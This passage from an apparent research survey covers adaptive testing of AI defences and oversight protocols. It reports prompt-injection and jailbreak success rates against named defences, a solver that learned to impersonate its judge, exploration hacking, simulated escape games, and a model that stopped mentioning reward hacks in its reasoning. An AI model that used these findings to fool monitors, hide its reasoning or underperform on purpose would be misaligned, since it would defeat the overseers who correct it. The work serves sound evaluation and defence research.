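AutoAttack is partly adaptive, because it searches for a new change to every image on every classifier, but its methods and goal stay the same whatever the defence does. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each real class a spare "dummy" class. If an altered image of a cat lands in the dummy class for cats, the system still answers "cat". AutoAttack tries only to move the image out of the real class, so it often moves it into the matching dummy class and the answer stays the same. Under AutoAttack, the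 defence's robust accuracy was 58.61 percent. An attack that used the defence's own definition of a wrong answer reduced this to 29.52 percent, so the evaluation gap was at least 29 percentage points.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object more generally that AutoAttack's results don't show how close they are to the worst case. They ran a large pool of attacks and kept the best result for each image, then built smaller combinations of attacks that came close to those results with fewer queries. When changes to the images were measured by their overall size, a combination using 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 defences.

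The ranking of defences depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. On CIFAR-10, using a limit other than RobustBench's usual one moved 17 defences by at least five places. A ranking of oversight protocols could also change if the tester allowed twice as many attempts or slightly larger pieces of work.

Privacy research has had the same trouble with fixed attacks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing people's faces from a trained face-recognition model. They changed only the standard attack's objective and step size. On one set of photographs, the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier recognised rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. Under the standard attack, the classifier recognised 10.5 percent of reconstructions with the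 NegLS defence and 15.1 percent with TL-DMI. The ranking reversed under the strongest attack for each defence, with 69.2 percent recognised for NegLS and 45.9 percent for TL-DMI.

The measured success rate also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructed faces. For one model, the usual classifier recognised 43 percent of them, while a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples recognised 90 percent of the same images. Improving the attack would not have revealed this error, because the attack had already succeeded on many of the faces that the usual classifier missed.

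### Twelve defences of language models

Gradient attacks on images take little compute and usually outperform people. Text is harder to search because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and a small change in wording may have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues point out that people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. When developers test defences against more than old collections of attacks, they often run general-purpose attacks with little compute.

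In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defence.

The researchers consider the gradient-based attacker unreliable for text and tested it against only one defence. The second attacker was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, updating its weights according to its scores. It made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each target. The third used an evolutionary search, in which one language model proposed eight candidates at a time and another scored them from 1 to 10. The search kept a varied pool of good candidates to build on. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

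| What the defence does | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Adds an optimised instruction | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
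| Uses a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hides a check from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| Hides a check from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of AI agents. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign on the same test was 2 percent. For these three defences, the evaluation gap was around 94 percentage points.

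Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to compare the defences. They mostly followed the test in each defence's original paper, so the tasks and the definition of success differ. The attackers differed too. PIGuard's 71 percent could mean that it is harder to beat than Circuit Breakers, that its test was harder for the attacker, or that the attack on it was less well chosen.

The results for MELON are a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the protocol. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without a description of the defence and 95 percent with a full one. An attacker who could learn only by trial and error could therefore exploit most of the defence's weakness. Keeping the rules of a similar protocol secret might help an overseer, but much less than the original test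 had suggested.

The search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. It also uses the share of scenarios, whereas the competition's detailed results use the share of submissions, and a defence that stops 99 percent of submissions could still be beaten in every scenario.

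Automated attackers sometimes raised their score without doing what the researchers wanted, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. Counting a false success can overstate the loss, so the result may no longer be a lower bound on the worst case. In an oversight test, someone should confirm that the backdoor works before counting it as damage.

### Adaptive tests that change the ranking

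A developer choosing between two defences may care less about the exact success rates than about which defence is better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, show that testing with a fixed attack can favour the wrong one. They tested AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The attacker controls a pop-up on the page and tries to get the agent to enter login details, grant a permission or download a file.

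The fixed and adaptive attackers used the same 180 pages. The fixed attacker used the same default pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker was a small language model that read a description of the defence, saw how the defence responded, and had up to ten tries at each page. The researchers then ran the chosen version of each page three more times, so a lucky success during those tries did not count by itself. Browser agents see a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while computer-use agents see only the screenshot.

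| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injected content in the screenshot, was easily the best defence against the fixed attack. Against the adaptive attack, it did worse than DeAction on browser agents and worse than In-Context Defense on computer-use agents. DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task, and In-Context Defense puts examples of careful behaviour in the prompt. Neither is clearly a good choice. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the browser agent.

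The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of about 92 percent for both kinds of agent, but this is weaker evidence of the effect of adaptation than it seems. Nine of the eleven browser-agent defences had hardly reduced the success of the fixed attack either, so the fixed test was already enough to show that they didn't work.

The researchers then trained a detector on their own attack pages, and the attack's success rate fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 to 76.7 percent with the browser agent. The zero success rate appears to have been measured on the fixed pages, because the study compares it with the old detector's results on those pages. Nobody seems to have run the adaptive attacker against the new detector, which is the test that KataGo's defences failed.

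*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) reports another, less clear reversal. It compares two ways of training a model to ignore injected instructions. BCT trains the model to give the same output with and without the injection, while ACT trains its internal activity to stay the same. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded 4.4 percent of the time against BCT and 29.6 percent against ACT. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model succeeded 57.4 percent of the time against BCT and 37.0 percent against ACT.

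The fixed and adaptive figures come from different sets of tasks, which could explain some of the reversal. ACT also did better than BCT against the adaptive attacker on three of the other four models. On the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT did better but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

Testing fixed and adaptive attacks on different cases can also distort the gap between their success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* takes the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence and averages these rates across defences. On one model, the average rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. But the adaptive attacks were tested on 40 cases, a "vulnerable subset" of the 420 used for the fixed attacks. If these cases were easier to attack, the fixed attacks would have done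 better on them too. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the increase came from the choice of cases, and would take few resources.

Sometimes an adaptive attack does worse than a fixed one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the language model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and an adaptive one 2.6 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the lower rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, since they tried only one handmade adaptive attack on one weak model.

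Since the adversary could still use the fixed attack, Progent's worst case is at least 4.2 percent. *AutoDojo* (2026) also reports some adaptive results below the fixed ones, partly because its rules forbid the attacker from reusing the attacks it started with. That rule is reasonable for measuring the search for new attacks, but a tester estimating the worst case should let the adversary use any of the scripted attacks too.

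### Frontier models

The most capable commercial models resist fixed attacks far better than most of the systems above. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

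| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

For Opus 4.8, the adaptive search appears 50 times as successful as the fixed transformations, partly because of how the study counts attempts. It counts each of the six transformations of a request as a separate attempt, but a whole tree search as one. The fixed attacks succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, so they succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0 percent. The search succeeded on 667. Measured by requests, the search was therefore at least eight times as successful.

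The middle row shows how much a fixed-attack score depends on the script. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewrite with no feedback did almost as well as the search. A tester who used only the transformations would have missed attacks that needed no adaptation. The study used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, so the differences between models may be partly due to the attacker.

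Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more than 90 percent of the time. The tree search failed on more than nine requests in ten. Franco points out that at these rates, a company handling millions of conversations a day could still face a steady stream of harmful answers. For an oversight protocol, a 5 percent success rate might be tolerable for small thefts of computing time but far too high for a sabotage attempt that needs to work only once.

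### Which defences researchers audit

An audit in which almost every defence fails may reflect how the researchers chose the defences more than how well defences work in general. Carlini, Rando and colleagues explain that the academic community rarely treats breaking one defence as a research contribution. Attack papers tend to present a weakness that breaks many defences at once. A month of failed attempts to break a defence would probably be hard to publish too.

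Nasr and colleagues picked twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, not at random. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used a clearer rule, covering the defences at one conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. It left out two with mathematical proofs (certified robustness) and one that claimed protection only against attackers with less access. Its finding that seven of the nine could be at least partly broken is therefore a better guide to how often such claims failed at the time.

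*AutoAdvExBench* has the widest search, although its purpose was to build a benchmark. It started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that definitely described a defence, had public code, and differed enough from one another. The researchers could run the code from only 46 of these. Searching so widely removes the bias towards defences that someone already knew how to break, but requiring code that runs introduces a bias towards well-maintained code.

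The chosen samples are enough to show that a near-zero score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety, but not to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They are even less informative about complete oversight protocols, because most of the defences they cover are a single model or a detector that judges one input at a time. None of the audits described here tested random human review or suspended the attacker after a failed attempt.

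### How much computing power to allow

Several of the adaptive attacks described above needed little computation. The web-agent attacker used a small open model and at most ten tries. In Franco's study, the adaptive attacks that worked usually did so within one or two rounds of refinement. A developer might reasonably object that no real attacker would use as much computation as Nasr and colleagues allow, but that objection doesn't apply to these attacks.

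The results of a resource-intensive search can also be reused in many attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested pages that their attacker had optimised against one agent, unchanged, on two others under the same defences. Average success rates ranged from 84 to 95 percent.

Whether a defence passes can also depend on how many attempts the test allows. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model itself failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so they would have passed a test that stopped at 200. But suppose each live attempt carried a 4 percent chance of permanent suspension, as in the earlier example with random audits. An attacker who couldn't rehearse in private would then have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of making 247 attempts without being suspended.

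In the same study, a filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is a counterexample to the idea that every defence fails against a persistent attacker. However, the attackers had no access to the filter's internals, and a filter that stops leaks may do nothing about other kinds of harm.

### AI agents that build attacks

Adaptive tests have depended on a few experts, which makes them expensive and hard to repeat. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do this work. The agent gets the paper and code for an image defence and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The benchmark includes 51 defences with their original research code and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for students.

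In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real defences. Another agent broke 54 percent of the exercises and 21 percent of the real defences. Which agent did better depended on whether the code was tidy. Testers who check their adversary on planted weaknesses therefore need to plant them in something as messy as the real protocol, or they may pick the wrong adversary.

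With success rates this low, a developer would have learned very little from such an agent's failure to break a defence. If 90 of 100 published defences had a weakness and the agent broke 21 of them, 69 of the remaining 79 (87 percent) would still be weak.

Agents have since become much better at a related task, writing general attack algorithms and not just attacks on one defence. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent starts with 33 published methods and their results, proposes a new method, tests it within a fixed computing budget, and uses the result to plan the next. *Claudini* then scores the finished algorithms on targets the agent has not seen.

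The best existing method succeeded on 47.5 percent of held-out requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that checks messages for harmful content. Algorithms from two separate runs of the agent reached 75 and 80 percent. The agents' best algorithm succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82 percent for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed that algorithm on other models and a different task.

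Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. These attacks also need full access to the target's weights. *Claudini* argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. This standard would address one of the main reasons for using scripts, since two laboratories could give the same agent the same budget and compare results even though the attacks changed with each defence. They would also have to keep the agent's version fixed, or a protocol might seem to get worse only because the attacker had improved.

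Companies can also train a model to be the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained by self-play to attack other models. It had some success against every model it trained against. The researchers also tested it on ten new scenarios in which it tried to make a coding agent leak data. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply lessons from one to another, as a real adversary could when facing several teams that use the same monitor. The researchers still expect people to find kinds of attack that the model hasn't found.

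## Running the test when overseer and adversary are language models

In poker and Go, a computer can list the legal moves, work out who won and play thousands of games overnight. Tests of AI oversight usually have none of these advantages. The adversary's move may be a 400-line code change or a page of argument, and someone has to judge whether an attack worked. One episode can take a long agent run, several monitor calls and an hour of an engineer's time. The most serious failures may also be so rare that they never occur during training.

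Researchers have mostly avoided these problems by using tasks with known answers, especially mathematics. A wrong solution that convinces the overseer serves as a proxy for sabotage, and a program can immediately check whether the solution is wrong.

### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) estimates whether each is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The prover earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

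The researchers want the verifier to meet two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier accepts its solution. Soundness, a worst-case condition, means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same family of models could write. The researchers treat the verifier as the leader in a Stackelberg game and prove that, if provers could write anything, the game has an equilibrium exactly when both conditions can hold. Real language models can't write everything, and training may not find the equilibrium, so in practice the researchers look for a verifier that is hard to fool.

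Each round of training has three steps.

1. Train a verifier on solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. Train a prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the training data for the next verifier.

Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. Giving equal weight to each earlier prover resembles fictitious play.

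The prover's reward turned out to matter a great deal. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's solutions to that problem. The version that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A sneaky prover gets a reward of 0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for a correct solution with the same score. An unconvincing solution gets −1 whether it is correct or wrong, so the prover has to learn to write solutions that are both wrong and convincing.

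Another version gave a fixed penalty to any answer that didn't suit the role. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions, but in a distinctive style. The researchers suspect that the verifier could separate good solutions from bad by style, without checking the mathematics. With the better reward, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but could do little better than guess in the last. A scripted test could have the same flaw if one person wrote all the attacks, because a monitor could score well by recognising that person's style.

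To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. They counted the training steps until an attack succeeded, a measure close to the training-compute robustness used in Go. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. When the verifier was ten times larger, in any round after the first, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues call these tests far from complete.

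A larger verifier wasn't always better. One with as much compute as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. The researchers can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either result, but the first is a reason for caution about using a copy of an agent as its monitor.

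Attacks on the small verifier also seemed to work on people. Contractors with a minute per solution became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work as the training rounds went on. But this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In a better study, which collected 15,983 judgements under a 45-second limit, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later training rounds.

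A scripted version of the same test is much easier to run. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to difficult science questions and told it to defend a wrong one to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198. The paper notes that testing two fixed strategies can't establish a limit on how often an adaptive prover would succeed.

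### Training debaters against a judge

Debate gives the overseer a second strong model to point out flaws in the first one's work. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement on questions about long stories. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, which is also one of the clearest adaptive tests of an AI judge.

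In the first experiment, which had no debate, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions and a smaller model, Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Because the judge's weights never changed, this in effect trained an approximate best response to a fixed overseer.

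The solver's reward kept rising, but after a while its answers became less accurate. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly always by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Testing the judge only on the untrained solver's work would therefore have measured its best performance.

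The researchers then added a critic, which shared the solver's weights and was trained at the same time. If the solver received a share $r$ of the votes, the critic's reward was $1-r$. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver no longer showed the same tricks. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when trained directly on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also held up as training went on, which matters when nobody knows the right answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

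In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that study's tasks were too easy for its models.

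To look for cycles, they matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Both players improved at first and later levelled off, with no clear cycling. But each player met only opponents from within 5 percent of the training run, so this check could miss a slower cycle. Matching the final critic with solvers from the whole run, as PSRO's table of pairings does, would be more informative.

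A bigger limitation of the experiment as a worst-case test is that it rewarded the solver for winning, and the easiest way to win is often to be right. Even the solvers that the researchers told to give wrong answers ended up about as accurate as the others, because training overrode the instruction. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but it doesn't measure how the judge would do against a model that was really trying to get wrong answers accepted. To measure that, a tester should reward the solver only when it is both wrong and convincing, as in the prover-verifier game.

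In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used untrained debaters on programming and logic tasks, adding a debater improved verdicts for only three of five pairs of models. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A tester can measure this ability in each model separately before running any debates.

### When the real system is stronger than the test adversary

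A company may want to know whether its protocol will hold against next year's model, which it can't yet test. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the outcome depends on the capabilities of both overseer and adversary. They had language models of different strengths play the two roles in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, planting and finding backdoors in short programs, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

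They gave each model a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_O$ and the adversary's is $E_A$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}.$$

They then compared these ratings with the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, which measure general ability by having people vote on the better of two answers. They modeled the relationship in three stages. A player too weak to understand the game gains nothing from small improvements in general ability. Past that point, its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability, then levels off when the player can't do any better.

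The slope of the middle stage determines how far a test result applies to a stronger adversary. Suppose an overseer stops the test adversary 90 percent of the time, and the real system is 400 points stronger in general ability than the test adversary.

| Adversary's rating gain per point of general ability | Overseer's success against the real system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 1 | 47% |
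| 2 | 8% |

The slopes varied greatly between games. In the backdoor game, the adversary gained more from general ability than the overseer did. In debate, the judge improved with ability while the debaters' rating stayed about the same. A tester therefore needs to measure the slope for the specific protocol, using adversaries of several strengths.

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a single 400-point step works half the time and two 200-point steps each work 76 percent of the time. The two steps would both succeed 58 percent of the time, but using three steps would lower that figure again. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a 400-point gap was 51.7 percent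 in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the backdoor game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The chances were lower for larger gaps.

Even these figures may be too favourable to the overseer, because the researchers only told the adversaries to attack and didn't train them against a particular overseer. In the escape game, stronger models were hardly better adversaries than weaker ones, which may be because they all used much the same strategies. Training could make that gap much larger if stronger models learned more from it. The researchers also warn that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out.

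The best approach is probably to train adversaries of several strengths against the same protocol and see whether the loss rises with strength. If the strongest available model is already the adversary, the tester can widen the gap between adversary and overseer by weakening the overseer instead. Kenton and colleagues did this by stopping their judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The solver then fooled the judge much faster. Letting the solver respond to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge reached when the solver could not respond.

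Weakening the overseer is a limited substitute for using a stronger adversary. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver have similar designs and training, while people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways. The tester should also measure the capability gap between overseer and adversary on the task itself. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems unaided, and the supposedly stronger solver scored slightly lower than that before training, then surpassed it.

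### Adversaries that hold back

Language models can also do worse as adversaries than their abilities allow. Some refuse to play, so Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the escape game. Others comply but do it badly. For example, when Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned the instruction to the judge.

An overseer can also look effective because the adversary is incompetent. In the test of Sonnet and Haiku, four runs ended because Sonnet's replies were in the wrong format, and the protocol counted them as rejections. In the backdoor game, stronger models scored higher mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding the working ones. A tester should therefore report how often the adversary produced a working attack separately from how often the overseer caught one. If an adversary produces a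 working backdoor in 20 percent of attempts and the overseer catches half of those, only 10 percent of attempts succeed. An adversary whose backdoors always worked would succeed half the time against the same overseer.

Training usually fixes refusals and clumsiness, since the model gets more reward for attacking well. It may not fix deliberate underperformance, because training can't reinforce good attacks that the model never tries. A lack of good attacks to reinforce was probably also the problem with the chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained. When a model avoids good attacks on purpose, researchers call it exploration hacking.

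In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers built reasoning models that underperform on purpose, and these models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their full ability. Earlier researchers had trained models without such reasoning to imitate a weaker model, and reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden ability. The new models were built to resist, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models would. But it does mean that a long training run with no successful attacks is weaker evidence for the protocol than it looks.

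If the adversary model refuses to explore some kinds of attack, the tester can have people or a different model write working examples, then train the adversary to imitate them before reinforcement learning starts. Using a model from another company also helps, because it is less likely to avoid the same attacks, though it may be weaker overall.

The planted weaknesses described earlier can also check the search here, but only if the adversary can't tell them from real ones. Otherwise, a model could pass the check by exploiting every obvious planted weakness while concealing a real one. Testers should therefore plant the kinds of mistakes that the protocol's developers have actually made.

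### Checking apparent wins

A test can involve two judges. The overseer's judge is part of the protocol, so the attack succeeds if the adversary persuades it to approve a backdoor. The test also needs a scorer to decide whether the approved code really contained a backdoor, but an adversary that fools only the scorer has done no harm.

Kenton and colleagues could distinguish the two because a program compared every final answer with the correct one. The backdoor game allows nearly the same check. The adversary's program must pass the original tests and give a wrong output on an input the adversary names, and running the program shows whether it meets each requirement.

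The escape game is much less reliable. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and then decides whether the AI escaped. In 12 percent of the games, it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. An adversary trained on this game might learn very little about escaping and instead learn which stories the narrator tends to count as escapes.

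Scoring errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attacks work, and the scorer wrongly counts 1 percent of the failures as successes. It would report about 110 successes, only 10 of them real. Training the adversary on these scores would mostly teach it to fool the scorer. The tester might then miss an attack that a better-trained adversary would have found.

The solution is to train the adversary with a scorer that needs little compute, then check the results with a more reliable one. Engineers can run the backdoors that the first scorer passed, or a sample of them if there are too many. They should also check samples from several points in training, since the first scorer may become less accurate over time. If the reported success rate keeps rising while the confirmed rate falls, the adversary is learning to exploit the first scorer.

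The overseer's side can also win by making false claims. In the debates with the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solver or falsely accused it of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A test that counted only caught errors could reward this, because a critic that objects to everything catches every error. The tester should also run honest work through the protocol and count how much of it the overseer wrongly rejects.

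### Training on the overseer's signal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of misconduct. But if training penalises those signs, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving as before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model could sometimes earn its reward through a shortcut, known as a reward hack, instead of solving the task properly. A penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

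*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

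If the 26 percent increase is a fair measure of how much the number of shortcuts grew, every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61 percent improvement while the behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

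If a protocol relies on reading the agent's reasoning, the right opponent for it in an adaptive test is an adversary that has learned to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. The tester should train that adversary as a separate copy and never deploy it. It is dangerous for a company to train its working agent on the same signal, because the protocol then loses the evidence it relied on and the company may mistake the lack of evidence for good behaviour.

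A company can reduce this risk by keeping at least one signal out of training, such as a second monitor or manual audits, and regularly comparing it with the signals used in training. If the main monitor reports fewer problems but the audits find as many as before, the monitor has become less informative. A comparison run like Google's, without the pressure on the signal, can show whether training caused the change.

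Prover-verifier training raises the same concern, because it rewards the prover for reasoning that looks convincing to an overseer. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's reasoning may make the model better at hiding its intentions. The training also made their prover less accurate than one trained only to be correct. They suggest leaving the model's reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a proof that others can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested this by keeping a solver fixed and training a translator to rewrite its solutions. The solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

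## Sample sizes, search effort and reporting

A test of an oversight protocol produces counts, such as no successful attacks in 300 attempts. The measured success rate can differ from the attack's true rate by chance, and more trials reduce that error. But repeating the same attack can't show how well a better one would do, so a tester has to divide the budget between measuring known attacks and looking for new ones.

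### Confidence bounds for one attack

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is just under 1 percent. This limit applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials with no successes, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range where plain sampling is computationally infeasible.

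The usual margin of error, two standard errors either side of the average, fails when there are no successes because it runs from 0 to 0, wrongly implying certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. For 0 successes in 300, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3 percent. Its upper end is slightly higher than the limit above because the interval allows for error in both directions.

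If 20 attacks each fail 300 times, an upper limit on the success rate that covers all 20 at once with 95 percent confidence is about 2 percent. This also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 tasks with ten attempts each, and success depends only on the task, the tester has only 30 independent results. The 95 percent limit for a single attack considered alone then rises to 9.5 percent.

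### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, since $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$. This assumes that all targets are equally weak. If the attack always works on 1 percent of targets and never on the rest, 100 tries on each target still break only 1 percent of them. Both cases have the same average success rate, and the tester can tell them apart only by attacking each target several times.

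Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five language models the same 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

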